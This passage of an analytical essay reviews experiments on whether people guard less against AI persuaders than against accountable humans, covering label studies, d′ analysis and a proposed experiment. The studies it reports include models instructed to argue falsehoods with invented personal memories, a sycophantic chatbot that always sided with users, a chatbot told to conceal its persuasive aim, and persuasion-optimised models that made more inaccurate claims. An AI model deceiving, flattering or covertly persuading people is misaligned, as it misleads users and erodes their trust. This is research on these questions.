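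Honesty learned on checkable questions might carry over to questions that can't be checked. In *RLHS*, assistants trained only on immediate ratings of shopping conversations also did worse on general tests of truthfulness. Those whose raters saw a simulated outcome before rating did better on the same tests. Both good and bad habits can evidently spread from one subject to another. But the general tests had answer keys too, so they couldn't show whether the improvement extended to questions that have none.

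## Whether a missing cue leads listeners to accept or to reject

Readers have to decide whether to believe a model's answers however it was trained, and they usually have few accountability cues to help them. Premise 5 is that the lack of such cues does not itself make people suspicious. If people distrusted any source with nothing to lose, they would be more guarded with a machine arguer than with the neighbour who sells heat pumps, and the argument's conclusion would be backwards.

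One view is that listeners believe what they hear unless they find a reason to doubt it, in which case missing cues would tend to lead them to accept an argument. The other is that listeners keep their own opinion unless they find a reason to change it, so missing cues would tend to lead them to reject the argument.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

Sperber and colleagues think that understanding a speaker involves tentative trust. In their example, Andy objects that champagne is too expensive for Joan to bring to a dinner party, and Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy had thought Joan was a badly paid academic. To see the point of the reply, he has to interpret it as if he were going to accept it, so he takes Barbara to mean that Joan is well off, though he may still not believe her.

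Tentative trust leads to acceptance "only if" vigilance finds no reason to doubt. This condition supports premise 5 less than it first seems to, because it makes the absence of doubts necessary for acceptance but not sufficient. Sperber and colleagues deny that people accept claims by default, but they allow that tentative trust may bias people towards acceptance, which would be reasonable if most speakers are honest.

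Maynard writes that vigilance "looks for reasons to doubt, not reasons to trust", and that people provisionally accept a claim when nothing triggers doubt, because examining every claim thoroughly would take too much effort. He thinks a language model may get past healthy vigilance much as a new virus can infect a healthy person whose immune system cannot recognise it.

He attributes this to honest non-signals such as fluency and warmth. Someone who talks fluently about heat loss has usually studied it, but a model's prose is equally polished whether or not the content is right. An engineer who patiently works out what a stranger's house needs gives up an afternoon, while a model can respond just as warmly and attentively with almost no sacrifice. A model also seems disinterested, which would be reassuring in a human adviser because he would have one less motive to mislead. But the company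 behind the model may well have interests even though the model has none.

People ignore many signals that take no effort to send, such as an advertisement for "the best boiler in Britain". Maynard gives three reasons why they may not ignore a model's. First, a model's answer looks as if it took knowledge and work, while everyone knows that an advertiser can write anything. Second, the model has no visible motive, unlike the advertiser, who plainly wants a sale. Third, the model answers the reader's own question, while the advertiser's slogan is the same for everyone.

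Chatbot users know that a chatbot can write a page in seconds, but knowing this may not make them much less likely to believe what it writes. Maynard cites experiments in which fluent statements seemed truer even to people who knew enough to reject them, and others in which the effect persisted despite an explicit warning. But he accepts that people learned to distrust advertising during the twentieth century and might learn to treat machine text more carefully too.

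He expects the effect to be weaker under five conditions:

- Someone has warned users that the system may be unreliable or may try to mislead them.
- They know that they are making an important decision.
- They have repeatedly seen the system fail and received clear feedback about it.
- They know the subject well.
- They are comparing its answer with other sources.

A woman who is about to spend thousands of pounds on a heat pump and has collected three quotes meets at least two of these conditions. The hypothesis therefore applies mainly to casual questions, where people have little reason to check.

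### Starting from doubt

Mercier sees much less danger of gullibility. Believing everything one hears would benefit only creatures whose interests coincide, such as bees in a hive. Humans instead have what he calls open vigilance, a set of mechanisms that let them accept most messages that benefit them and lead them to reject most of those that would do harm.

Mercier thinks that when these mechanisms err, they usually do so towards rejection. He describes people as "too hard rather than too easy to influence", and says they are more likely to dismiss good information about vaccines or climate change than to accept falsehoods. He also notes that leaflets and automated calls have a net effect close to zero in presidential elections. On this view, a listener has one less reason to change her mind when a source lacks accountability cues.

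This conservatism protects people's existing beliefs. A reader with no opinion about heat pumps has little to protect, and Mercier accepts that people with nothing else to go on will believe claims that seem intuitively right. Even a stubborn reader can respond to a good argument, so a machine could persuade her without giving her any reason to trust it as a source.

Suppose three groups read the same five paragraphs in favour of heat pumps. Researchers tell the first group that an engineer wrote them, tell the second that a machine did, and tell the third nothing about the source. If people accept an argument unless they have a reason to doubt it, all three groups should be about equally convinced, unless the first group suspects the engineer of trying to sell heat pumps. If people need a reason to trust the source, the first group should be the most convinced. The other two should be less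 convinced by about the same amount, since neither knows of anyone who would be held accountable for a mistake.

A third possibility is that people dislike machine text. The group with the machine label would then be less convinced than both of the others. An experiment needs the group that is told nothing to distinguish this dislike from the effect of a missing cue.

### The same text under different labels

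*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports almost exactly this experiment, with 1,601 Americans. GPT-4o wrote a message supporting each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each participant read one message. The researchers told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

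Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 1.04 points less with the machine label than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). The machine label differed from no label by only 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Most participants believed the labels, including 94.6% of those who saw the machine label. Excluding those who didn't widened the gap between the machine and human labels to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance.

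The result is evidence against a large penalty for machine authorship, but not against a small one. Gallegos and colleagues also chose topics on which few people hold firm views, so participants had little reason to resist changing their minds. Both labels described the author as an expert, which suggested competence. The human expert had no name, employer or record, so readers could not have held him to account. The experiment therefore compared an unaccountable machine with a human who was almost as unaccountable, whereas listeners can hold the neighbour in the original argument to account.

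Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The label, shown on a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, stated that the content was AI-generated. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 points with it. A test planned in advance ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

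A simple explanation for this is that participants knew they were talking to an AI even without the label. When asked afterwards whom they had talked to, 98–99% of participants in every group said an AI chatbot, including those who saw no label. The experiment therefore can't show how they would have responded if they had thought they were talking to a person, though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research, including work on conspiracy beliefs, that found little difference. It does show that people can change their minds substantially even when they know they are talking to a machine.

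A machine label did reduce persuasion in an experiment on office emails. Karabelnicoff and Madsen, in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (2025), analysed answers from 232 professionals who read exchanges set in an imaginary London marketing agency. One employee asked another for advice, and participants estimated, before and after reading the reply, how likely the first employee was to follow the advice. People had written all the emails, but half of the participants saw "(Edited by ChatGPT)" in the sign-off. Their estimates rose about 7 points less, out of 100, than those of the other participants.

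The label mattered much less than the adviser or the argument. Estimates were about 21 points higher with a reliable adviser than with an unreliable one, and about 19 points higher with a strong argument than with a weak one. Both effects were about the same with and without the label. So participants seem to have deducted something for the use of ChatGPT and then judged the email as they otherwise would have. They were predicting what someone else would do, so some may have been thinking of a colleague's prejudice against ChatGPT rather than their own.

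Missing accountability does not easily explain the 7-point drop, because the adviser was still a colleague in the same office, whom the other employee could blame if the advice turned out badly. The label may instead have suggested that the adviser had made little effort. *LLM or Human?* (2026), which reviews research on disclosure, describes a study by Rae that is consistent with this. When a label disclosed AI use, readers thought the writer less qualified and less hard-working, although their trust in the quality of the text did not change.

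In another experiment, *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested how labels affect people's ability to recognise bad reasoning. 505 Americans rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5, and half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One comment argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Depending on their group, participants read that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or they read nothing about the source.

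| What readers learned about the source | Average rating of the logic of fallacious comments | Average trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| Nothing | 2.40 | 2.83 |

The label made little difference to ratings of comments without fallacies, which averaged 3.84. Readers therefore rated good reasoning only about half a point above bad when they thought a human had written the comments, compared with about 1.3 points when the comments were labeled as machine-written. These readers were more sensitive to the quality of reasoning they attributed to a machine, which is the opposite of what the argument's conclusion predicts.

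The machine label had nearly the same effect as no label, as one would expect if people need a reason to trust and a human author provides one. Readers in the two groups with mainly human authorship also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they checked less. The word "human" alone seems to have reassured them, even though they had no way to hold anyone to account because the researchers had blurred the commenters' names.

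Unlabelled comments did worst, which is also a little strange because people normally assume that readers write the comments under a news story. Perhaps participants took an explicit statement that a human wrote a comment as a sign that someone had checked. The participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies and were rating logic, so they were all somewhat on their guard. Nahar and colleagues didn't measure whether the comments changed anyone's mind.

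### Lower trust without lower influence

People often say they trust machine text less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust because people considered that use less legitimate. According to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers in one study trusted news articles less when a label attributed them to AI, even though they judged the articles accurate and fair.

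*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* also describes an experiment in which labeling headlines "AI-generated" made them seem less accurate, whether or not they were true and whether a person or an AI had written them. The researchers who ran it thought readers had taken the label to mean that no human had supervised the work. If they are right, some of the distrust comes from the lack of a responsible person, and naming an editor on the label might reduce it.

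However, readers can give a text a lower trust rating and still be persuaded by it. They may remember the argument but forget its source, or consider machines unreliable in general but find these particular reasons convincing. Gallegos and colleagues measured attitudes directly, citing earlier evidence that people's ratings of political messages don't always match how much the messages change their attitudes.

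Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, measured both trust and influence. They had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. One group saw no banner above the conversation. The others saw a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human", one that warned that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong, or one that added to this warning that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

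The plain label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two warnings lowered participants' trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. But participants who saw a warning were about as sure as the others that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. They also felt just as understood and cared for, and the flattery may have influenced them through those feelings.

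The paper's title implies a clearer difference between trust and influence than these results show. With the warnings, participants' belief that they were right fell by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations. That isn't statistically significant, but it is only slightly smaller than the fall in trust in the chatbot's performance. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and their confidence intervals include one of that size. The warnings may have reduced the chatbot's influence by an amount too small for even this large experiment to measure reliably.

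### Machines as neutral parties

A machine's lack of stakes could even make people more willing to accept its arguments. Somebody who suspects every heat-pump installer of wanting a commission may prefer to ask a chatbot that would not earn one. Maynard thinks a visible motive is one of the main reasons people are sceptical, so they should be less sceptical of a source without one.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia whether they would turn to an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in each of 30 situations. The situations ranged from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone. Students chose an adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28% of the time. They mostly preferred the chatbot for factual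 questions and people for social and moral ones. Students who had said they trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose the chatbot.

This is weak evidence that people see machines as neutral. The study was small and exploratory, and a student who avoided all three kinds of human could choose only between two machines. The questionnaire measured how much students trusted each source, so a student who picked the chatbot may have thought it better informed rather than less biased. The preference for the chatbot on factual questions suggests this.

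Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment gives stronger evidence that motives matter. A third group saw the same AI label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use to persuade them and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot was the same, but support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Participants argued back more in their own minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label.

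People's defences therefore do work against a machine when people have a specific reason to doubt it. Knowing that it was a machine, with no reputation to protect, gave them no such reason. This is quite close to premise 5. It also fits Maynard's expectation that a warning would make people more vigilant, although half of the persuasion remained even after participants read the instructions.

It is less clear that the chatbot's apparent neutrality made participants less wary when they hadn't seen the disclosure. The researchers had told all participants that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even those without the disclosure could have guessed that somebody wanted to persuade them. The order to conceal the goal may have alarmed people more than the goal itself, because the order was evidence of an intention to deceive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed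 everything together, so they can't say which part made the difference.

### Which readers become suspicious

On persuasion, the results mostly support premise 5. Telling people that a message came from a machine, rather than saying nothing about its source, barely affected how far they changed their minds about policies or quarrels. This doesn't show that people believe whatever doesn't make them suspicious, because the policy messages and the campaign chatbot both offered evidence, and Mercier's conservative listener would respond to evidence too. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, readers who knew nothing about the source gave the poor reasoning low ratings.

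Mercier's view fits the results on stated trust better, at least in that experiment, where a human label raised trust and a machine label left it about the same as no label did. The human label gives human writers an advantage over machines, but people don't seem to reject what they read when it is missing. Neither account predicts this whole pattern, and the email results don't fit it, because people marked down a human adviser for using a machine.

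Some people react to the AI label more strongly than others. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, it reduced persuasion among older participants by about 3 points compared with the human label. Age was the only one of the five characteristics they examined that made a clear difference, so the result needs to be replicated. *LLM or Human?* reports that people who view AI favourably lose less trust when they learn that it was used.

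The setting may also matter. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, in which attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only if participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and machine profiles. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) contrasts this experiment with a second one, which found no significant effect of a label. If the first result holds more widely, people would be warier of machine text among online reviews, where they can compare it with human text, than in a chatbot conversation, where every reply comes from the machine.

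Some readers also doubt machine text that carries no label. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, 99 Polish students each read one of three dialogues in which an AI assistant gave advice about exercise and mental health. They rated the accurate dialogue 5.30 out of 7 for credibility, a moderately pseudoscientific one 3.73 and a wildly pseudoscientific one 3.36. Students who more readily admitted the limits of their own knowledge gave lower ratings to the pseudoscience but not to the accurate advice. They were no better than the others at recognising that a machine had produced the dialogue, so their scepticism probably came from the content.

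None of these label experiments found that people were more persuaded by a text because they thought a machine had written it. Under Premise 5, then, a machine is about as persuasive as an anonymous human, or slightly less so, and the claim that people are less vigilant against machines needs other support. Believing two sources equally can still be a mistake. If an engineer who would lose customers by being wrong is right more often than a source that would lose nothing, a reader who believes them equally trusts the second too much.

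## Whether machines persuade better than people, and whether they do so with falsehoods

When researchers put different labels on the same text, it persuaded people about as well when attributed to a machine as when attributed to an unnamed human. But machines and people normally write different texts. When each side has made its own case, machines have often been more persuasive, and in the largest contest so far they beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

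A chatbot may persuade the woman who is considering a heat pump more than her neighbour does simply because it gives her better reasons, and changing her mind for good reasons isn't a lapse of vigilance. Greater persuasion by machines therefore doesn't by itself establish the argument's conclusion, that vigilance is weaker against an optimized machine arguer than against a human persuader. To test that conclusion, researchers have to mix true and false claims and record how often listeners accept each kind.

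### Accepting more and judging worse

Signal detection theory expresses a listener's sensitivity as a number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). If she accepts a share H of the true claims she hears and a share F of the false ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z(x) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share x of the area to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A listener who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0. Her criterion is

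c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2,

and a lower c means that she accepts claims more readily. In an invented example, she hears claims from people and from a machine, and her response to the machine could take either of two forms:

| Source | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Machine, first case | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Machine, second case | 80% | 45% | 0.97 | −0.36 |

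If half of the claims are true, she judges 75% of them correctly with people. Her accuracy stays at 75% in the first case and falls to 67.5% in the second, so she is worse at telling true claims from false ones only in the second case.

The first case could still count as weaker vigilance in another sense. Kubsch treats misplaced trust as a matter of the criterion, so on his account a reader can be under-vigilant even if her sensitivity has not dropped. He judges her by how she uses the evidence she has, whether or not the claim turns out to be true, so a lower criterion is a fault only when nothing she knows about the source justifies it. If she had good reason to think the machine was right nine times in ten and people only six, she would be sensible to accept more of what the machine told her.

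### A quiz with paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring both quantities. The researchers recruited 1,242 Americans online, of whom 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. To motivate both groups, they paid a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee, to the 50 most persuasive humans and to the most accurate quiz takers.

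Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice "may or may not be helpful". Some of the advice supported false answers with shameless claims of personal knowledge. One human, who had to argue that Darwin didn't sail on the Beagle, said the ship was the Terrier and claimed to have read all the letters between Darwin and the captain. Claude said the ship was the Endeavour and claimed to remember studying this in a history of science class.

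| Persuader | Quiz takers followed true advice | Quiz takers followed false advice | Accuracy after true advice | Accuracy after false advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers who worked alone answered 70.2% correctly. "Following" advice here means choosing the answer the persuader wanted, so people who would have chosen that answer anyway also count as following it.

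Claude was more persuasive in both directions, and its lead was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer. Because rates near 90% have little room to rise, that difference alone isn't enough to match the result to the second case in the invented example. d′ allows for this limit. Liu and colleagues didn't calculate d′, but their averages give rough estimates of 1.42 with human persuaders and 1.31 with Claude. The criterion changed more, from −0.33 to −0.55.

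Even that small loss of sensitivity may come from the choice of questions. A third of the question pool asked for predictions, such as whether the Tesla share price would be higher in two weeks. Nobody knew the answers yet, so the researchers counted advice as true if it matched the recent trend. Without these questions, d′ is 1.84 with humans and 1.81 with Claude, while the criterion is −0.35 with humans and −0.65 with Claude. Dropping instead the 12 questions that almost everybody answered correctly on their own gives d′ values of 1.18 with humans and 1.04 with Claude. So Claude mostly made people readier to accept what it told them, and may also have made them slightly worse at judging it. Estimates from group averages can't show whether a difference this small is real.

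A readier listener benefits if the source is honest enough. Let t be the share of a persuader's advice that is true. If people went on following advice as they did in the quiz, their accuracy would be

82.4t + 55.1(1 − t) with Claude, and 78.0t + 62.4(1 − t) with a human.

When half the advice is true, quiz takers with a human partner score 70.2%, the same as they would have scored alone, and those with Claude score 68.8%. The two groups score the same when about 62% of the advice is true. If 90% were true, quiz takers with Claude would score 79.7% and those with a human partner 76.4%. Whether people are worse off because a machine convinces them more easily therefore depends largely on how often the machine is right.

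Quiz takers also learned about their partner during the quiz. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed humans, and this gap shrank by about a point with each question. The decline was clear only for false advice. After staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, the same experience made almost no difference.

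Sceptical people may be more likely to have that experience, so it may not have caused the whole drop. However, the same should have been true of people with human partners, who showed no drop. Whatever the reason, people held the machine's record against it at least as much as they did a person's, which is some evidence that human defences work.

Liu and colleagues later tested another model, DeepSeek v3. They compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment, on the two kinds of question that both experiments used. Quiz takers followed its true advice about as often as a human's, and its false advice more often (34.7% compared with 28.2%). The estimated d′ is 1.79, again close to the human 1.84. The two groups took part at different times, so this comparison is weaker than the one with Claude.

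### What happens to the truth when a machine gets more persuasive

The persuaders in the quiz lied because the researchers had told them to. A developer or a political campaign would more likely ask a model to be persuasive without saying how. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied this kind of request in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for it.

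Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with AI models against a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and against 200-word messages written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversation was more persuasive than the written messages, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. No human persuaders took part, so listeners had no one they could identify, meet again or punish, and the study can't show whether machines persuade better than people. Some later writers have still described it as a comparison between machines and people. Maynard, for instance, writes that the machine's messages changed attitudes more than "human-written equivalents".

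It is much more informative about accuracy. The researchers used a language model to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a second model with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers also scored a sample of the claims, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84. Of all the claims, 81% scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

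The researchers then tried to make the models more persuasive. In one method, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. A second model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the GPT-4o model chose the one it predicted would persuade most. This resembles approval training, but it uses change of opinion instead of a rating, and it selects among a model's replies without altering the model itself. When they applied it to two open models from the Llama family, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and hardly changed persuasion.

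Other ways of increasing persuasion did more damage to accuracy:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o released in March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points more | 12.5 points lower |
| Telling the March GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence | Greater than with other instructions | 62%, compared with 78% |
| Telling GPT-4.5 to do the same, second experiment | Greater than with other instructions | 56%, compared with 70% |
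| Telling GPT-4.5 to do the same, third experiment | Greater than with other instructions | 72%, compared with 82% |

OpenAI trained both versions of GPT-4o by methods that outsiders can't inspect, so the first row doesn't show why the later one was more persuasive or less accurate.

In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained 22.1 checkable claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9, about seven times as many, while true claims rose about threefold, from 4.7 to 15.5.

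The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one of the Llama models to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but wasn't more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards seeing inaccuracy as a by-product. One plausible reason for the inaccuracy is that a model told to supply many facts runs short of accurate ones.

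This is only partly reassuring. Listeners who spotted the false claims should have found the machine less convincing, so if a falsehood persuaded them about as well as a truth, they probably missed it. But nobody measured how the same listeners handled falsehoods from people, so the finding doesn't show that machines are harder to judge than people.

### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

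Studies comparing the persuasiveness of machines and people have produced mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes some studies in which machine messages matched or beat human ones and others in which they did worse, and attributes much of the variation to context. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), GPT-4 was more likely than human opponents to increase agreement in conversation. The human opponents were crowd workers who didn't know the people they were trying to persuade and had no bonus to win. A machine might beat them simply because they weren't very skilled or weren't trying very hard.

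Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set out to test machines against better human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations, using models that included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first three experiments, listeners rated one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a machine for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

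| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved by the humans | Machines' lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies that everyone would argue about, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the machine, see which of their own conversations had worked and read what the machine would have written. After this coaching they moved opinion by 1.0 point more, a difference that could have been due to chance. None of the individual persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the machines'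 average.

The fourth experiment used real money. Eighteen fundraisers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, asked people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. They increased the average gift by 6.6p, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p.

In September 2026 the researchers went back to the listeners. After five to ten months, the machines' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Little of the machines' original lead remained. Neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation.

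A policy has no correct rating, so these experiments can't yield a d′, but they do contain some evidence on whether listeners notice falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' claims and found that the share that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's impression that the partner had "lied or made things up". People also felt they had learned a lot from false claims about as often as from true ones.

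That result suggests that content vigilance works poorly, at least on policy questions where few people know the figures. But it offers little support for the argument's conclusion, because the conversations included human persuaders as well as machines. If listeners rarely notice falsehoods from anyone, they can't become much less sensitive to them when the speaker is a machine. Some models were also more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

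### Nobody had a name

The argument compares a machine with a human who has something to lose. The human persuaders in these experiments risked very little.

| Study | Could listeners identify the human persuader? | Would they knowingly meet again? | Could they penalise a false claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | No | Only for the rest of the ten questions | Only by ignoring later advice |
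| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | There was none | There was none | There was none |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | No | No | Only by ending the chat |

In both contests with people, the bonuses rewarded persuasion, with no deduction for dishonesty. Listeners in the 2026 experiments didn't know whether they were talking to a person, let alone one with a reputation as a world champion debater. A doorstep fundraiser has a visible face, a badge and an employer who takes complaints, but in the experiment listeners saw only the fundraiser's text, as they did with the machine.

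This was a sensible way to compare writing skill, but it removed the difference in accountability that the argument relies on. If neither side is accountable, a lack of accountability can't explain why one side wins. Human persuaders had slightly more to lose in the quiz than in the policy conversations, because a quiz taker who caught a lie could ignore the same partner on later questions. But quiz takers didn't penalise human partners in this way, so even that small deterrent seems to have had no effect.

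One part of the 2026 research counts more directly against accountability as an explanation for the machines' lead. The machines normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made some of the machines wait and write short messages. The models didn't follow instructions about length precisely, so the researchers changed the target each day. If E was the average length they wanted, M the average so far and p the share of the conversations already completed, the next target was

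(E − pM)/(1 − p).

For example, if the goal was an average of 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, its target for the rest would be 45.

The slowed machines were 4.2 points less persuasive than the fast ones and did no better than the coached debaters. The researchers think this is because a fast machine can deliver more factual content. Accountability doesn't explain the difference, since a slow machine has no more reputation to protect than a fast one. Listeners also found the slowed machines more human, but that evidently wasn't enough to make them as persuasive as the fast ones.

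Confident wording is a less certain explanation. In the quiz, Liu and colleagues estimated that words such as "absolutely" and "completely" accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's nearly 8-point lead. People may have trusted these words as a commitment, though nobody had really made one. But in the 2026 experiments, the machines used fewer of these words than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive.

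Whether people believed they were talking to a human or an AI doesn't seem to have mattered much either. In the quiz, 91% of people who chatted with Claude and gave an answer recognised it as an AI. Among those who chatted with a human, 157 said their partner was human and 161 said it was an AI. These two groups followed their partner's advice about equally often. This fits the label experiments, although the groups are too small to rule out a modest difference.

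Human persuaders might do much better if listeners knew them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that text messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and that the machines' lead over strangers may not extend to a friend or a doctor. The woman choosing a heat pump might then be readier to believe her neighbour than a chatbot. If he spoke firmly only when he was sure, his manner might also help her tell his good advice from his guesses.

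### The missing experiment

A proper test of the argument would vary whether the speaker is a human or a machine, whether the speaker is accountable or anonymous, and whether the claim is true or false. The quiz is a good starting point because its questions have correct answers. Each quiz taker would hear both true and false claims from one of the four kinds of speaker.

The accountable human would appear under his real name and meet the same quiz taker again in the next round. She would see the right answers after each round and could deduct money from his pay for a false claim. The anonymous human would give no name and would leave after one question. For the accountable machine, a named company would pay the quiz taker whenever the machine misled her. Nobody would be responsible for the anonymous machine. Quiz takers would have to understand these arrangements before they started, since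 a penalty they didn't know about couldn't affect their judgment.

The experimenters couldn't order speakers to lie, as in the original quiz. Fining people for falsehoods they were told to defend would make little sense, and quiz takers who knew about the order wouldn't blame them. The experimenters should instead give every speaker a file of evidence, sometimes thin and sometimes misleading, and let the speaker decide how firmly to argue. False claims would then arise much as they do in ordinary advice, through carelessness, honest error or the hope of a bonus.

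Speakers would need to be free to choose how firmly they argue, because accountability would probably raise sensitivity mainly by making their confidence more informative. The researchers would also have to keep message length and speed equal, or the machine's greater output would confound the comparison again.

The possible results would look quite different from one another. The values of d′ below are invented:

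| If this is true | Accountable human | Anonymous human | Accountable machine | Anonymous machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability helps listeners, whoever the author is | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Accountability helps only with human speakers | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Machine arguments are harder to judge for some other reason | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Machines are only more convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

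The first two rows would support the argument's explanation, and the first would also suggest that penalizing developers could help listeners. The third would make the conclusion true for reasons unrelated to accountability. The fourth would mean that the machine changes the criterion but not sensitivity. The existing quiz gives rough values for only two of the four columns, the anonymous human and the anonymous machine, and those values are close.

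Such an experiment is feasible. In the quiz, the rate at which people followed false advice had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Suppose accountability changed the acceptance of false claims by 10 points more for human speakers than for machines. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 280 quiz takers for each of four kinds of speaker (human or machine, accountable or not). That is roughly 1,130 people in all, somewhat more than Liu and colleagues had. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take four times as many.

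A second stage could separate accountability's effect on the speaker from its effect on the listener. The researchers would show the accountable humans' messages to new readers, with the names and penalties removed. If these readers judged the claims just as well, the benefit would come from speakers being more careful. If they did worse, the benefit would depend on readers knowing that the speaker had something to lose.

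## Whether a good argument needs an accountable speaker

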